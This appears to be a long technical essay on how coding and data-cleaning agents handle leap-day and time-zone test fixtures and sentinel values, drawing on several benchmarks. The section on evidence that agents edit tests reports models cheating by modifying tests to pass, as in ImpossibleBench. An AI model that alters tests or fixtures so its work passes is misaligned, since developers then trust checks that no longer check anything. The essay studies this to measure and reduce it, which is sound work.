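An agent could easily have a reason to choose 28 February. With the second version of the code, the test stops with an error about a day that is out of range for its month. This makes the fixture look wrong, and changing it makes the test pass. If an agent instead replaced the fixed date with today's date, the test would not check a leap day again until 2028.

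The last row of the table shows that 28 February is also a useful fixture, because it catches code that ignores the extra day in 2024. A thorough test suite would include both dates. A second expected answer would also help catch changes to the leap day. If the company counts every renewal from the original start date, the fourth renewal falls on 29 February 2028, and a test that also expects this date will fail if someone moves the start to the 28th.

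Coverage tools, which measure how much of the code the tests run, may not reveal the loss. If the programmer wrote the month-end rule as a separate branch, the edited test no longer runs that branch and coverage drops slightly. But if a date library applies the rule, the same line of the company's code runs for either start date, and coverage stays the same.

A coding agent that looked at the tests later would probably not notice either. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent set-ups 314 code changes from ten Java projects and asked them to update the affected tests. They scored how well the agents found those tests with F1, which combines the share of affected tests an agent found with the share of its choices that were right. The average was 59.9 per cent for tests that had started to fail, but only 35.8 per cent for tests that still passed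 and no longer checked the new behaviour properly. One such test removed line breaks before comparing two texts, so it kept passing after developers changed where the line breaks went. The agents mostly ran the tests and repaired what failed, so they had no reason to look at tests that passed. The subscription test lost its value because its fixture changed rather than the code, but it also gives an agent no failure to follow up.

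Running a test against code known to be wrong is a more reliable check. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) counts an agent's test as a success only if it passes on the new version of the code and fails on the old one. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 met this standard for 77.5 per cent of the tests it wrote. A further 19.9 per cent were redundant: they ran without error but gave the same result on both versions. The edited subscription test would also be redundant if the old version had the Azure bug.

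### Offsets that look like typing errors

Most computers get their time-zone rules from the tz database, which volunteers maintain and the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) publishes. For each region, it records how far local clocks were ahead of or behind UTC and when that offset changed, and some of the entries look like mistakes.

Nepal is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC. A program that stores offsets in whole hours will fail on Indian time (+05:30), while one that stores them in half hours will handle India correctly but fail on Nepal. An agent that rounds a fixture's +05:45 to +05:30 therefore removes the only check for the second fault. Even careful testers can leave out fractional offsets. A contributor to the project-management program Redmine tested a date repair in five time zones, from 12 hours behind UTC to Samoa at 13 hours ahead. These zones are good for catching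 off-by-one-day errors, but all five offsets are whole hours.

Samoa skipped Friday 30 December 2011 when it moved to the other side of the international date line, changing its UTC offset from −10:00 to +14:00. A table of daily sales in the capital, Apia, should have no row for that date, but a cleaning agent that fills gaps in daily data would invent one.

The missing day also makes two ways of measuring time give different results. Subtracting the dates gives two days between noon on 29 December and noon on 31 December, but only 24 hours pass. A test of daily loan charges could use those dates to check that the program uses the intended method. If an agent moves both dates to the following week, the two methods give the same result, and the test passes even if the program uses the wrong one.

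Offsets from before standard time can include seconds because towns set their clocks by the sun. IANA's *Theory and pragmatics of the tz code and data* explains that the database represents this period with local mean time, which depends on a place's longitude. From 1891 to 1911, legal time in France was 9 minutes and 21 seconds ahead of Greenwich outside railway stations and 4 minutes and 21 seconds ahead inside them. Irish clocks were 25 minutes and 21.1 seconds behind Greenwich from 1880 to 1916. The database's source files can hold the tenth of a second, but the compiled files that programs read cannot.

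Programmers sometimes run into these offsets by accident. In *Test time zone functions with recent-ish dates!*, ddrake describes testing time-zone code with a placeholder date from the 19th century. ddrake expected 18,000 or 21,600 seconds (five or six hours), but the program returned 21,036, which matches Chicago's local mean time before American railways adopted standard time on 18 November 1883.

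The advice in ddrake's title is sound for that test, since the date was arbitrary and an agent would have improved the test by replacing it with a recent one. In a test of historical time zones, the same replacement would remove the case the programmer wanted to check. The expected answer can help distinguish the two. If the test expects 21,036, somebody chose the old date on purpose, but if it expects 21,600, the date is probably an accident.

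The tz database also has a sentinel, the time-zone abbreviation -00, which it uses for periods when a place was uninhabited. The numerical offset is zero, the same as for UTC, but IANA explains that the minus sign marks the offset as undefined. An agent that changed -00 to +00 would not affect any calculations, but the entry would then assign a local time to an uninhabited place.

### What conversion to UTC does to a date

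Converting times to UTC is good practice for server logs and other records of past events because it lets programs compare events from different places. The conversion preserves the moment but can change the calendar date, and some dates don't represent a specific moment.

| Original value | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Birth in Kathmandu, 1 March 2024, 00:10 (+05:45) | Convert to UTC | 29 February 2024, 18:25 |
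| The same birth | Convert to UTC, then back with the offset rounded to +05:30 | 29 February 2024, 23:55 |
| The same birth | Round the stored offset to +06:00 | The local time looks right, but the moment is 15 minutes too early |
| British birth date, 17 June 1984, read as midnight (+01:00) | Convert to UTC | 16 June 1984, 23:00 |
| British birth date, 17 January 1984, read as midnight (+00:00) | Convert to UTC | 17 January 1984, 00:00 |
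| 1 January 1900 in Paris, read as midnight (+00:09:21) | Convert to UTC | 31 December 1899, 23:50:39 |

The recorded birthday of the child in Kathmandu becomes 29 February. If an agent then removes the time of day, nothing in the record shows that the date was originally 1 March.

A birth date has no time zone, so converting it to UTC requires assuming a time of birth. In a British customer table, the conversion moves birth dates during summer time back a day but leaves most winter ones unchanged, so a test whose only fixture is a January birthday would pass despite the error.

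The Paris row shows that after the same conversion, a search for a sentinel such as 1900-01-01 can miss it, as happened with 1200-01-01 after the calendar change. The new value, nine minutes and 21 seconds before midnight, looks even more like corrupt data than the old one.

Other mistakes depend on when the program runs. Arkency's *The timezone bug that hid in plain sight for months* describes code that converted dates in US Eastern time with the wrong seasonal offset, so its tests passed in summer and failed in winter. Midnight on 20 June 2023 should become 04:00 UTC regardless of when the program runs. The developer exposed the bug with a test that repeated the conversion under three system time zones. An agent that saw the failure in January could have made an ordinary test pass by changing the expected time to 05:00, but the test would have failed again when the clocks went forward.

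Storing future appointments only in UTC can also make them wrong if time zone rules change. IANA gives the example of a meeting at 13:00 in Dublin on 1 October. Ireland is an hour ahead of UTC on that date, so the program stores 12:00. If Ireland abolished summer time before the meeting, the program would show it at 12:00 local time, an hour early. Storing the local time and the place avoids this.

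Converting times in old records to UTC can add precision the originals never had. Some registrars took the time on birth certificates from the church clock, which could differ from railway time in the same town. IANA warns that many, perhaps most, of the pre-1970 entries in its time zone database are wrong or misleading, and that nobody should treat its local mean time offsets as meaningful. An agent that converts a birth time from 1895 to UTC produces a result that looks accurate to the second, although the clock may have been several minutes off.

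### Evidence that agents edit tests to make them pass

People were changing fixture dates to make tests pass before coding agents existed. An article shared by the newsletter Ruby Weekly describes a test that moved every issue's creation date to the Tuesday of the same week, with a comment that this made the test pass "on a Sunday evening". The test failed in 2019, the first year to start on a Tuesday since the edit.

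Some edits to fixture dates are harmless. When the JavaScript date library Moment became stricter about date formats, it began rejecting test dates such as 2013-02-01T-05:00, which has an offset but no time. markstos (2016) inserted midnight before the offset and noted that the meaning of the test had not changed. Deleting the offset would also have produced a valid date, but it would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to compare a date that had an offset with one that did not.

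No known published case involves an AI agent changing a leap day or a time-zone offset to make a test pass. The closest case is in *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026), which describes agents that wrote tests for a social application one feature at a time. Each agent reused an existing account called e2etester and added whatever data its own test needed. Each addition was reasonable by itself, but five tests ended up relying on different assumptions about the same account.

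Experiments show that models will edit tests when they cannot pass them honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had cheated. On repair tasks from real Python projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tests in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54 per cent of those that required two incompatible answers. In the second group, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by modifying the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

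Those models are now old, but *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports newer results on the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 modified tests in 21 per cent of sessions, and in 68 per cent when it had notes from earlier, harmless work. Claude Fable 5 did so in 11 per cent of sessions without notes and 14 per cent with them. These rates probably overstate the risk to a leap-day fixture in ordinary work, because the benchmark's tests are wrong and no honest solution can pass them. A programmer can pass the subscription test by fixing the code.

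Results from more ordinary tasks are more reassuring. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) checked 504 steps of work by four coding agents for signs of tampering. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version of the tests passed when the originals failed. The second check would catch a leap day moved to hide a current bug. It would miss the same edit if the code were correct at the time, because the original test would pass too. The lost test coverage would matter only when a later change broke leap-day handling.

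Agents also add useful tests. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found that 81.5 per cent of successful patches on a standard set of Python tasks edited a test file. When they planted small bugs in the repaired code, the agents' new tests caught 68.1 per cent of them, compared with 45.6 per cent for the existing tests in the same files. Because the benchmark restores its own test files before scoring, they did not grade whether the agents' edits to existing tests were necessary, and an agent that weakened a fixture would lose no points.

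Some agents rewrite stored test data in bulk. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied performance improvements by coding agents and found that 85 per cent of the test files OpenAI's Codex changed or added already existed. Most of these were regenerated "golden files", which hold the output a test expects, and came from a single project. Regenerating them is normal after an intended change in output. But if the subscription code wrongly returned 1 March when an agent regenerated its golden file, the test would then require the wrong date.

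In *Testing with Coding Agents*, the largest comparison of agents with human developers, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) examined 114,134 merged changes to Java projects. They found that 0.79 per cent of the test methods modified with an agent's help lost all their explicit checks, compared with 0.49 per cent of those modified by people alone. The losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may have come from moving checks into shared helper code, so the researchers do not conclude that agents weaken tests more often. Their measure would miss a subscription test whose start date an agent had changed from 29 to 28 February, because the line that checks the renewal date would still be there.

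## Benchmarks that count -1, 9999 and TEST as errors

Several experiments on tables test whether a model notices an odd value and excludes it from a calculation. Excluding the value is often right for an agent that only answers questions.

### A mean with and without -9999

*Handling non-numeric values during data cleaning*, Lavery's guide from the mapping-software company Esri, uses a map layer of wind turbines as an example. One column gives project capacity in megawatts, and some rows hold -9999 because the real figure is missing. The column has a maximum of 1,055.6, a standard deviation of 1,966.59 and a mean of −205.68, which is useless because no wind farm has a negative capacity.

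These figures are enough to estimate the correct mean. Let *q* be the share of rows that hold the code, and let *m* and *s* be the mean and standard deviation of the remaining rows. Then

(1 − *q*)*m* − 9999*q* = −205.68 and

*q*(1 − *q*)(*m* + 9999)² + (1 − *q*)*s*² = 1,966.59².

If -9999 is the only code in the column, *q* is just under 4 per cent and *m* is between about 174 and 189 megawatts. The range is narrow because the maximum limits how large *s* can be. The coded rows, fewer than one in 25, lower the mean by more than 370 megawatts, and leaving them out gives a sensible mean. Replacing the code with zero would make the mean about 4 per cent too low, and nobody would notice the error from the result alone.

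Lavery describes two ways to leave out -9999 without changing the table. One is a filter, and the other is a short expression that treats -9999 as null when the map is drawn. Both work even on a layer that belongs to someone else. Another tool permanently overwrites the values, and Lavery recommends it only to a layer's owner, with a note of what changed. The wind-turbine layer keeps its -9999s because its publishers want it to match the original source.

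A single rule for all negative codes can also introduce errors. When Esri imports data from the US Census Bureau, its script turns -555555555 into zero and every other negative number into null. An agent that turned every negative number into null would remove real zeros from averages. For example, the mean of 0, 10 and 20 would rise from 10 to 15.

### How RADAR plants its errors

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models can answer questions about flawed tables. Twelve data scientists chose public tables, wrote questions about them and removed any faults they found. Other experts then wrote programs that plant one of five kinds of flaw: missing data, bad values, outliers, inconsistent formats and contradictions between cells. Each program changes at most 10 per cent of the rows. The benchmark has 53 tasks, which yield 2,980 test instances across flaws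 and table sizes.

The "bad values" class covers "clearly erroneous or placeholder entries", with -1, 9999, TEST and the spreadsheet error #REF! as examples. Each planting program produces a flawed table *T*ₚ and a recovered table *T*ᵣ, in which the flaw has been dealt with. If *f* is the program that answers question *Q*, the correct answer is

*A* = *f*(*Q*, *T*ᵣ),

and the flaw must be placed so that *f*(*Q*, *T*ₚ) is wrong or fails. A model that leaves the flaw in its calculation therefore can't get the right answer except by luck.

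In one illustration with three taxi rides, a planted flaw changes the third fare from $28.75 to -1.00. The average fare per mile is then $2.13. A model can't recover the lost fare from the rest of the table, so it should drop the ride, which gives $3.27. The original data would have given $3.55. The -1 is an error because the program wrote it over a real fare.

The instructions make the task even easier, because the model doesn't have to decide whether a -1 might be intentional. They list the five kinds of flaw, name -1, 9999 and TEST as bad values, and tell the model to repair flawed data if it can and otherwise discard the row.

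### Results on bad values

Gu and colleagues tested nine models on a smaller set of 313 instances. Each model answered once by reasoning in text and once with a Python shell. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Clean, text only | Bad values, text only | Clean, with code | Bad values, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.9 | 1.9 | 75.5 | 9.4 |
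| GPT-4.1 | 17.0 | 11.3 | 98.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.0 | 32.1 | 84.9 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7 | 56.6 | 84.9 | 54.7 |
| o4-mini | 83.0 | 58.5 | 100 | 54.7 |

Letting models run code mostly fixed their arithmetic errors. With code, o4-mini answered every question about clean tables correctly, but only 29 of 53 about tables with bad values. The 59-point fall that Gu and colleagues highlight matches o4-mini's result on contradictory tables, its worst class. Code did not help the two strongest models with bad values. Gu and colleagues found that models with code often ran generic routines, such as dropping incomplete rows, without identifying the problem.

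An agent can find a placeholder and still choose a poor replacement. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to average the ages of Olympic gold medallists and correctly found three ages of -1. It replaced each with the athlete's average age across their other gold medals, even though other rows gave the athlete's exact age at the same Games.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake on a clean table of an object's movements. It applied a standard outlier rule and discarded valid measurements, although none of the movements was extreme, so it got the average speed wrong. This overcorrection affected only the calculation and left the table unchanged.

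These models are now old, and results for newer ones are limited. In August and September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested five newer models on the same 313 instances. With code, they scored between 32.6 per cent (MiniMax-M2.5) and 59.7 per cent (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). In 2025, o4-mini's scores on the six types of table, including clean ones, averaged about 68 per cent. The five newer models are not among the strongest systems of late 2026, which may do much better.

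Zhang and colleagues also had a model inspect each table five times before answering, with the rows in a different order each time. With these inspections and brief guidance, Qwen Plus correctly answered 49 of 53 questions about clean tables, but only 28 of 53 about tables with bad values. More detailed guidance raised its score on inconsistent formats from 28 to 38. Its score on bad values fell from 28 to 25, but that drop is small enough to be chance.

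That guidance sensibly told the model to identify a sentinel by its role in the table and by repeated conflicts with other columns, not just because a number was negative, large or rare. It also told the model to leave unusual but valid values alone. But the same prompt still contained the original RADAR instructions, which describe -1, 9999 and TEST as bad values.

Models also flagged rows in some of the 13 tables where human reviewers had found no error that could affect the answer. The instructions said not to list a row merely for being unusual. After five inspections in shuffled order, Qwen Plus and GLM-4.5-Air had each flagged at least one row in ten of these tables, and MiniMax-M2.5 had done so in three. Some of those rows may have held real errors that were irrelevant to the question, so these counts may overstate false alarms.

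When GPT-5 Mini read tables without code, it found all the relevant errors in 43.9 per cent of tables when the errors were near the top and 60.6 per cent when they were near the bottom. The gap was much smaller with code. An agent that cleaned a table by reading it could therefore replace some of a column's sentinels and miss others, leaving the column with two markers that mean the same thing.

### Agents that clean data to improve a prediction

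Unlike RADAR, *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2025) requires models to return a cleaned table. The researchers planted three systematic errors in each of three datasets from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share data and compete. The datasets covered passengers on the *Titanic*, meat consumption by country, and hotel bookings.

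An agent could inspect and change the data with Python, then submit its version. A fixed program trained a prediction model on the submitted data, tested it on clean rows that the agent never saw, and returned a score. The agent could revise and resubmit until it had used 200,000 tokens, and only its highest score counted. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each made six attempts per dataset.

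No model restored the prediction score to its level before the damage. On the hotel data, the hardest of the three, every model improved the score by less than 1 per cent, and human data scientists given an hour didn't improve it. With ten times as many tokens, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved it by 1.9 per cent.

The agents were best at finding values that made no sense by themselves or beside other values in the same row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that landlocked countries such as Nepal appeared to eat far too much fish, but its repair was to multiply the figures by an arbitrary 0.3. The agents usually missed errors that showed only across many rows. For example, no model noticed that every hotel booking from 2016 had ten days added to the time between booking and arrival.

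In the same dataset, the researchers deleted 70 per cent of the entries for Portugal in the country column for 2016 and 2017. Portugal was the most common country in the 2015 data, which they left unchanged. One run of GPT-4o handled the gaps correctly. In all the other runs, the agents filled them with "Other", which is itself a disguised missing value.

A script by o3-mini is closer to how agents are likely to treat sentinels. It replaced every negative daily room rate with the median of the other rates. Bendinelli and colleagues had not planted any negative rates, so any that the script changed came from the original data. They may have been mistakes, but the script would also replace a -1 that a hotel used to mark free stays. The instructions encouraged this by giving impossible negative values as an example of what to fix.

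Agents generally did better when given hints about where the errors were. But naming a column sometimes led an agent to lower its score by making a bad repair to a column it would otherwise have left alone. The agents also relied heavily on trial and error. Nearly 85 per cent of o3-mini's Python calls went into producing another version to submit.

### What these scores reward

RADAR and the Kaggle study test whether a model can find and handle an error, but neither includes a placeholder that the model should preserve. RADAR's experts cleaned their tables before planting errors, so they probably removed any sentinels in the original data.

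The gap can be written as a formula. Suppose a share *e* of the -1s in a table are errors and the rest are intentional. The share that an agent treats correctly is

*e* × P(repairs it | error) + (1 − *e*) × P(leaves it | intentional).

In RADAR *e* is 1, so the second term disappears. An agent that changed every -1 and repaired each one correctly would get full marks. In a survey where 5 per cent of the -1s are typing errors and the others mean "refused to answer", the same agent would treat only 5 per cent of them correctly. RADAR would give this agent the same score as one that checked the survey's documentation first.

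This matters less when the agent only answers questions. An average should leave out a -1 whether it is a mistake or a refusal, so RADAR rewards the right behaviour in that case. Its clean tables also penalise some overcorrection, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's lost measurements show. But discarding the whole row can be wrong when the answer depends on the odd value, as a count of current customers depends on 9999-12-31.

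The risk is greater if an agent applies the same habit to a source table. Developers who choose or train agents for high scores on this kind of benchmark may favour agents that remove placeholders automatically. This is an inference from how the scoring works, and no known experiment has tested it. Gu and colleagues warn that tuning a model to the benchmark alone could make it brittle, and they limited the benchmark to flaws with one objectively correct treatment.

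The Kaggle study's scoring protects a sentinel only when the sentinel helps the prediction. For example, if people who refuse to state their income are more likely to miss loan payments, a -1 in the income column helps to predict missed payments, and an agent that overwrites it will probably get a lower score. The agent can overwrite a sentinel that doesn't help the prediction without penalty, even if a payroll program or a monthly report depends on it.

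In other experiments, such values carry information. In the survey study by Nixon and colleagues, the agents' tasks include converting missing-value codes to a common scheme, so deleting the codes would be a mistake. To answer one question in the benchmark by Jia and colleagues, a model must identify which label for missing data is linked to the outcome under study, which it could not do if it had already removed the labels. Fadlallah tests cleaning agents on data in which an unusual value may be valid.

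## An experiment on leaving unusual but valid values alone

Fadlallah planted two kinds of odd value in the same tables: errors and correct values, such as a plausible spike in radiation. The cleaning systems had no correct version of the data to compare with. The experiment is only indirect evidence about sentinels, because a sentinel, unlike such a spike, is false if taken literally. But unlike RADAR and the Kaggle study, the experiment includes values that a system should deliberately leave alone.

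### Three datasets and seven configurations

The tables held German consumer loans, patient records and readings from radiation sensors. Each damaged version had 30 planted errors (33 for the patient records) and five unusual but valid values. Ten of the errors were missing values. The rest included wrong data types, values out of range and duplicate rows.

Seven configurations, labelled A0 to A6, each ran three times on both the damaged and the original version of every table, for a total of 126 runs. Only the 63 runs on damaged data have accuracy scores, because nobody had established which odd values in the original tables were errors.

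| | What the configuration uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Language model with column descriptions and up to ten sample rows | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| A1 | Ordinary checking program, no language model | 0.687 | 0.484 | 0.561 |
| A2 | A0 plus a statistical profile of the columns | 0.727 | 0.200 | 0.307 |
| A3 | A2 plus Python checks and reversible repair scripts | 0.884 | 0.267 | 0.402 |
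| A4 | A3 plus a search of 17 short reference records | 0.928 | 0.277 | 0.407 |
| A5 | A4 plus source ranking and a check on citations | 0.804 | 0.264 | 0.376 |
| A6 | A5 plus a policy of repairing only on sufficient evidence | 0.885 | 0.302 | 0.421 |

Precision is the share of flagged issues that were planted errors, recall is the share of planted errors that the system flagged, and F1 combines the two. The ordinary program found nearly half the errors and the best language-model configuration found 30 per cent, but A2 to A6 raised fewer false alarms.

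A0 did badly largely because it had only ten rows from a table of 1,000. Ten rows contain on average 1 per cent of the planted errors, and A0 found 0.7 per cent. The column profile and the Python checks brought the clearest gains. The scores from A3 to A6 are too close to rank, given nine scored runs each and no significance tests.

The language model was gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a computer with 16 GB of memory (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). It scores 9 on Artificial Analysis' general intelligence index (*gpt-oss-20b (High)*), while the leading model in September 2026 scored 66 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The strongest current models could do much better than A6. Fadlallah also limited each answer to 3,000 tokens, which may have cut some lists of errors short. The ordinary program's lead may also be smaller on real data, because planted errors can be more regular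 than natural ones.

### Six possible decisions

Fadlallah separates finding a suspicious value from deciding what to do about it. Each decision belongs to one of six classes.

| Decision | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe repair | The error is clear and strong evidence supports the correction | Putting timestamps into one format |
| Conditional repair | The correction depends on a stated assumption | Converting a unit that the data only implies |
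| Flag only | The value is suspicious but the evidence is too weak to change it | A sudden spike |
| Preserve | The value may be a real rare event | An extreme environmental reading |
| Human review | The case is risky or ambiguous | Conflicting evidence |
| Reject repair | A proposed change lacks support | Replacing an outlier only because it is extreme |

The last four all leave the data unchanged, so any of them would keep a sentinel intact.

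### Few repairs, and almost none correct

Fadlallah counts a repair as safe if it addresses a planted error that needed repair. A repair is unsafe if it changes a valid unusual value, or an error that the system should only have flagged or passed to a person. A repair is unnecessary if it matches nothing that Fadlallah planted.

Every repair falls into exactly one of these groups, so the three rates add up to 1 in a run with repairs and 0 in a run without. The sum of their averages is therefore the share of the nine scored runs that included a repair, and the second column shows the number of those runs.

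| | Runs with a repair | Safe | Unsafe | Unnecessary | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| A1 | 9 | 0.770 | 0.064 | 0.167 | 1.000 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| A3 | 4 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A4 | 5 | 0.556 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A5 | 2 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A repair can be safe by this definition and still be wrong. The ordinary program proposed repairs in every run, and most were safe, but none contained the right value. Only A3 ever proposed a right value. Its average match rate was 0.028, which would result from one correct repair out of four in a single run and none in the other eight.

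A3 to A6 had clean safety records largely because they seldom repaired anything. A6 made no repairs. Its conservative policy could not reduce unsafe or unnecessary changes, because A5 already had none. Zhou and colleagues call for cleaning agents that balance coverage against a measurable risk of error, but A6 achieved its low risk by giving up coverage.

Repairing less can still be the better choice. *DemandPrep* (Qian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can repair, delete, replace or keep each suspicious value. It tests a prediction model trained on the edited data and undoes the edits if they bring no gain. It undid the edits in 18 of 40 settings with planted errors. On a table of flights, a model trained on the untouched data was 98.5 per cent accurate, compared with 86.6 per cent after every available cleaner had run. On a hospital table, even replacing all known errors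 with the correct values lowered accuracy slightly. But on a table of beers, full cleaning raised accuracy from 15.1 to 19.3 per cent, so a policy of never editing would have missed an improvement.

Reference documents did not settle how to treat unusual values in Fadlallah's experiment either. The 17 records available to A4, A5 and A6 included policies on preserving them. Fadlallah measured how many words each decision shared with the evidence it cited, and the overlap was only about 4 per cent in A5 and A6. Paraphrasing lowers this figure, so it is a rough measure, but it gives little sign that the evidence guided the decisions.

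### Why a preservation rate of zero is hard to read

The preservation rate in the last column is

*valid unusual values flagged and then left alone* ÷ *valid unusual values flagged*.

If a system never flags a valid value, the score's denominator is zero and the score is reported as zero. The ideal system, which flags none of the five valid values, therefore gets the same score as one that flags and overwrites all five.

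The unsafe-repair rate helps to tell these cases apart, because any repair to a planted valid value would have raised it above zero. It was zero for every language-model configuration, so A3 to A6 did not overwrite the valid values. They may have flagged none of them, or flagged some without reaching a decision. A6, for example, flagged about 13 issues per run but made only three or four decisions. They may also have chosen "reject repair", which the preservation rate does not count.

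The ordinary program's rate of 1.000 means that it flagged valid values and changed none of them. Its unsafe repairs must therefore have been changes to errors that it should have flagged or referred to a person.

The unnecessary changes may matter more for sentinels. A sentinel code that was already in the loan table would be neither a planted error nor a planted valid value, so an agent's change to it would count as unnecessary. Fadlallah did not analyse individual cases, so it is unclear whether any of these changes affected such a code.

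### Reversible repair scripts

A3 to A6 also generated scripts that keep the original values when they change data, so that someone can restore them. All 72 scripts ran successfully. But in 25 of the 36 runs on damaged data, the configuration had chosen to make no repairs, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the scripts restore data.

A useful record of a repair contains the row, the column, the old value and the new one, so someone can tell the nulls that an agent wrote from those that were already there. *GitLake* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for whole tables, a system that records the state of every table at each change and can undo even an agent's deletion of a table. Unlike a whole-table undo, a record of single cells lets someone restore the sentinels and keep the agent's good repairs.

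Neither method helps until somebody notices the mistake. By then, a payroll run or a monthly report may already have used the altered data.

### When replacing a code with null is safe

Fadlallah's second example of a safe repair is replacing documented placeholder codes with null. This is safe if the code means only "value missing", the column allows nulls and does not use them for anything else, and no downstream system checks for the code. An analyst's own copy of the wind-turbine data, which uses -9999 for unknown capacity, can meet all three conditions.

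Many documented codes can't safely be replaced with null. Replacing 9999-12-31 with null, for example, can make current rows disappear from query results. A NOT NULL column would reject the null, which at least makes the mistake visible.

The loan data in Fadlallah's own experiment contains codes of this kind. *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), from the University of California, Irvine's public dataset collection, lists A14 for "no checking account" and A65 for "unknown/ no savings account", and reports no missing values. A14 is a known value, but A65 doesn't distinguish customers who have no savings account from those whose savings are unknown. The counts in *credit-g* (Hofmann, 2014), a copy of the same data, show how much information A14 carries.

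| Checking account | Borrowers | Share of bad credits |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrawn | 274 | 49% |
| 0 to under 200 marks | 269 | 39% |
| 200 marks or more, or a regular salary | 63 | 22% |
| None (A14) | 394 | 12% |

OpenML's *German-Credit-Risk* (2022), a simplified copy of the dataset, already has missing values in place of these codes. According to its description, a small Python script made the original codes readable. The copy has 394 missing values for checking accounts and 183 for savings, exactly the numbers of borrowers with A14 and A65, and nearly half of its rows have at least one missing value.

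An agent that dropped incomplete rows from this copy would lose all 394 borrowers in the group with the best repayment record. An agent that filled each gap with the most common remaining answer would list them as overdrawn. The share of bad credits among borrowers listed as overdrawn would then fall from 49 to 27 per cent, making that group look safer than people with money in their accounts.

The documentation may be wrong. UCI's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition, warns that the older dataset "suffers from severe errors in the coding information". The label for A14, "no checking account", could be one of those errors, because the people it describes repaid more reliably than people with the most money in an account, which is odd. If so, the script may have erased real account balances. The corrected edition also states that nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the data,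 yet the simplified copy has a column for it.

Fadlallah recognises that a change can be acceptable for a report but unsafe for an audit, and lists the meaning of placeholders as something an agent may need to know. But the experiment did not test that knowledge separately, so it cannot show whether knowing the meaning of placeholders would protect a code like A14.

### What a direct test would need

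A direct test could reuse much of Fadlallah's design, with sentinels in place of the valid unusual values. Some real errors should have the same stored value as the sentinels. In a survey that codes refusals as -1, for example, some of the -1s could be typing errors, with another column recording who refused. An agent then couldn't succeed by changing every -1 or by leaving them all.

Each table should come in several versions: one with no documentation, one that explains the codes in a file the agent has to open, and one that explains them in the instructions. Comparing the results would distinguish agents that don't know a convention from agents that know it and still overwrite the value. To test whether agents protect only famous sentinels, a further version could replace 9999-12-31 with an invented code, much as *Cleaning or Recalling?* replaces familiar names. The agent should receive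 all values as text, as in Wang and colleagues' system, so that a date library cannot destroy a sentinel before the agent decides what to do with it.

The score should cover every planted sentinel, whether or not the agent flags it:

*sentinels left unchanged* ÷ *all planted sentinels*.

Testers would need to report this measure beside the share of real errors the agent repaired correctly, because an agent that changes nothing gets a perfect score on the first measure. They should also run a few downstream programs, such as a count of current customers, on the table before and after cleaning.

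The test would have to be much larger than Fadlallah's. If an agent changes none of *n* independent sentinels, the true rate at which it changes them could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95 per cent confidence. Each of Fadlallah's configurations met 45 planted valid values in its scored runs, which gives an upper limit of 6.4 per cent even if they were all independent. Getting the limit below 1 per cent takes 299 sentinels. They would have to be spread over many different columns and tables, because a cleaning script usually applies one rule to a whole column and changes either all of its identical sentinels or none.

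## Experiments on unrequested changes to correct values

Two other experiments from 2026 measured changes to ordinary values that models should have left alone. In one, models replaced table entries with facts recalled from training, and in the other, they damaged documents over a long series of edits.

### Real names and invented ones

Most cleaning benchmarks use public tables about real hospitals, films or beers, so a model can score well by recalling facts instead of working from the data. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues separate recall from cleaning with a method called CoRe. They copy a benchmark table twice and replace the names with fictitious ones, made of English words in one copy and meaningless syllables in the other. The errors stay in the same cells, and values such as years and ratings do not change.

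The experiments covered four commercial models and four older ones that anyone can download. Each prompt contained 20 rows and a request for a list of corrections. The models had no tools, and the commercial ones ran with little or no reasoning before answering.

The film table shows the effect of recall most clearly. In 190 rows the release year is a range of three years, such as "2007 2008 2009", and the middle year is right in 167 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the right year for 91 per cent of the real films, but for only 18 per cent when the titles were made of English words and 13 per cent when they were made of syllables, although the ranges were identical. A separate test found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark's rows, so DeepSeek probably relied on knowledge of the films rather than of the benchmark file.

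In the hospital table, syllable names lowered DeepSeek's F1 for repairing names and locations from 0.88 to 0.16, but its F1 for finding the damaged cells was still 0.73. It could often detect that an unfamiliar value was wrong without being able to correct it, which is risky when an agent has permission to edit.

### The director test

These tables contain real errors. To test whether models also change values they should keep, Yang and colleagues deliberately gave 57 well-known films the wrong director. Their table lists Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken* (2008), which Pierre Morel directed. The reference table also lists Kubrick, so his name is the correct value for this task. The researchers changed related entries in other columns too, so that nothing in the table pointed to Morel.

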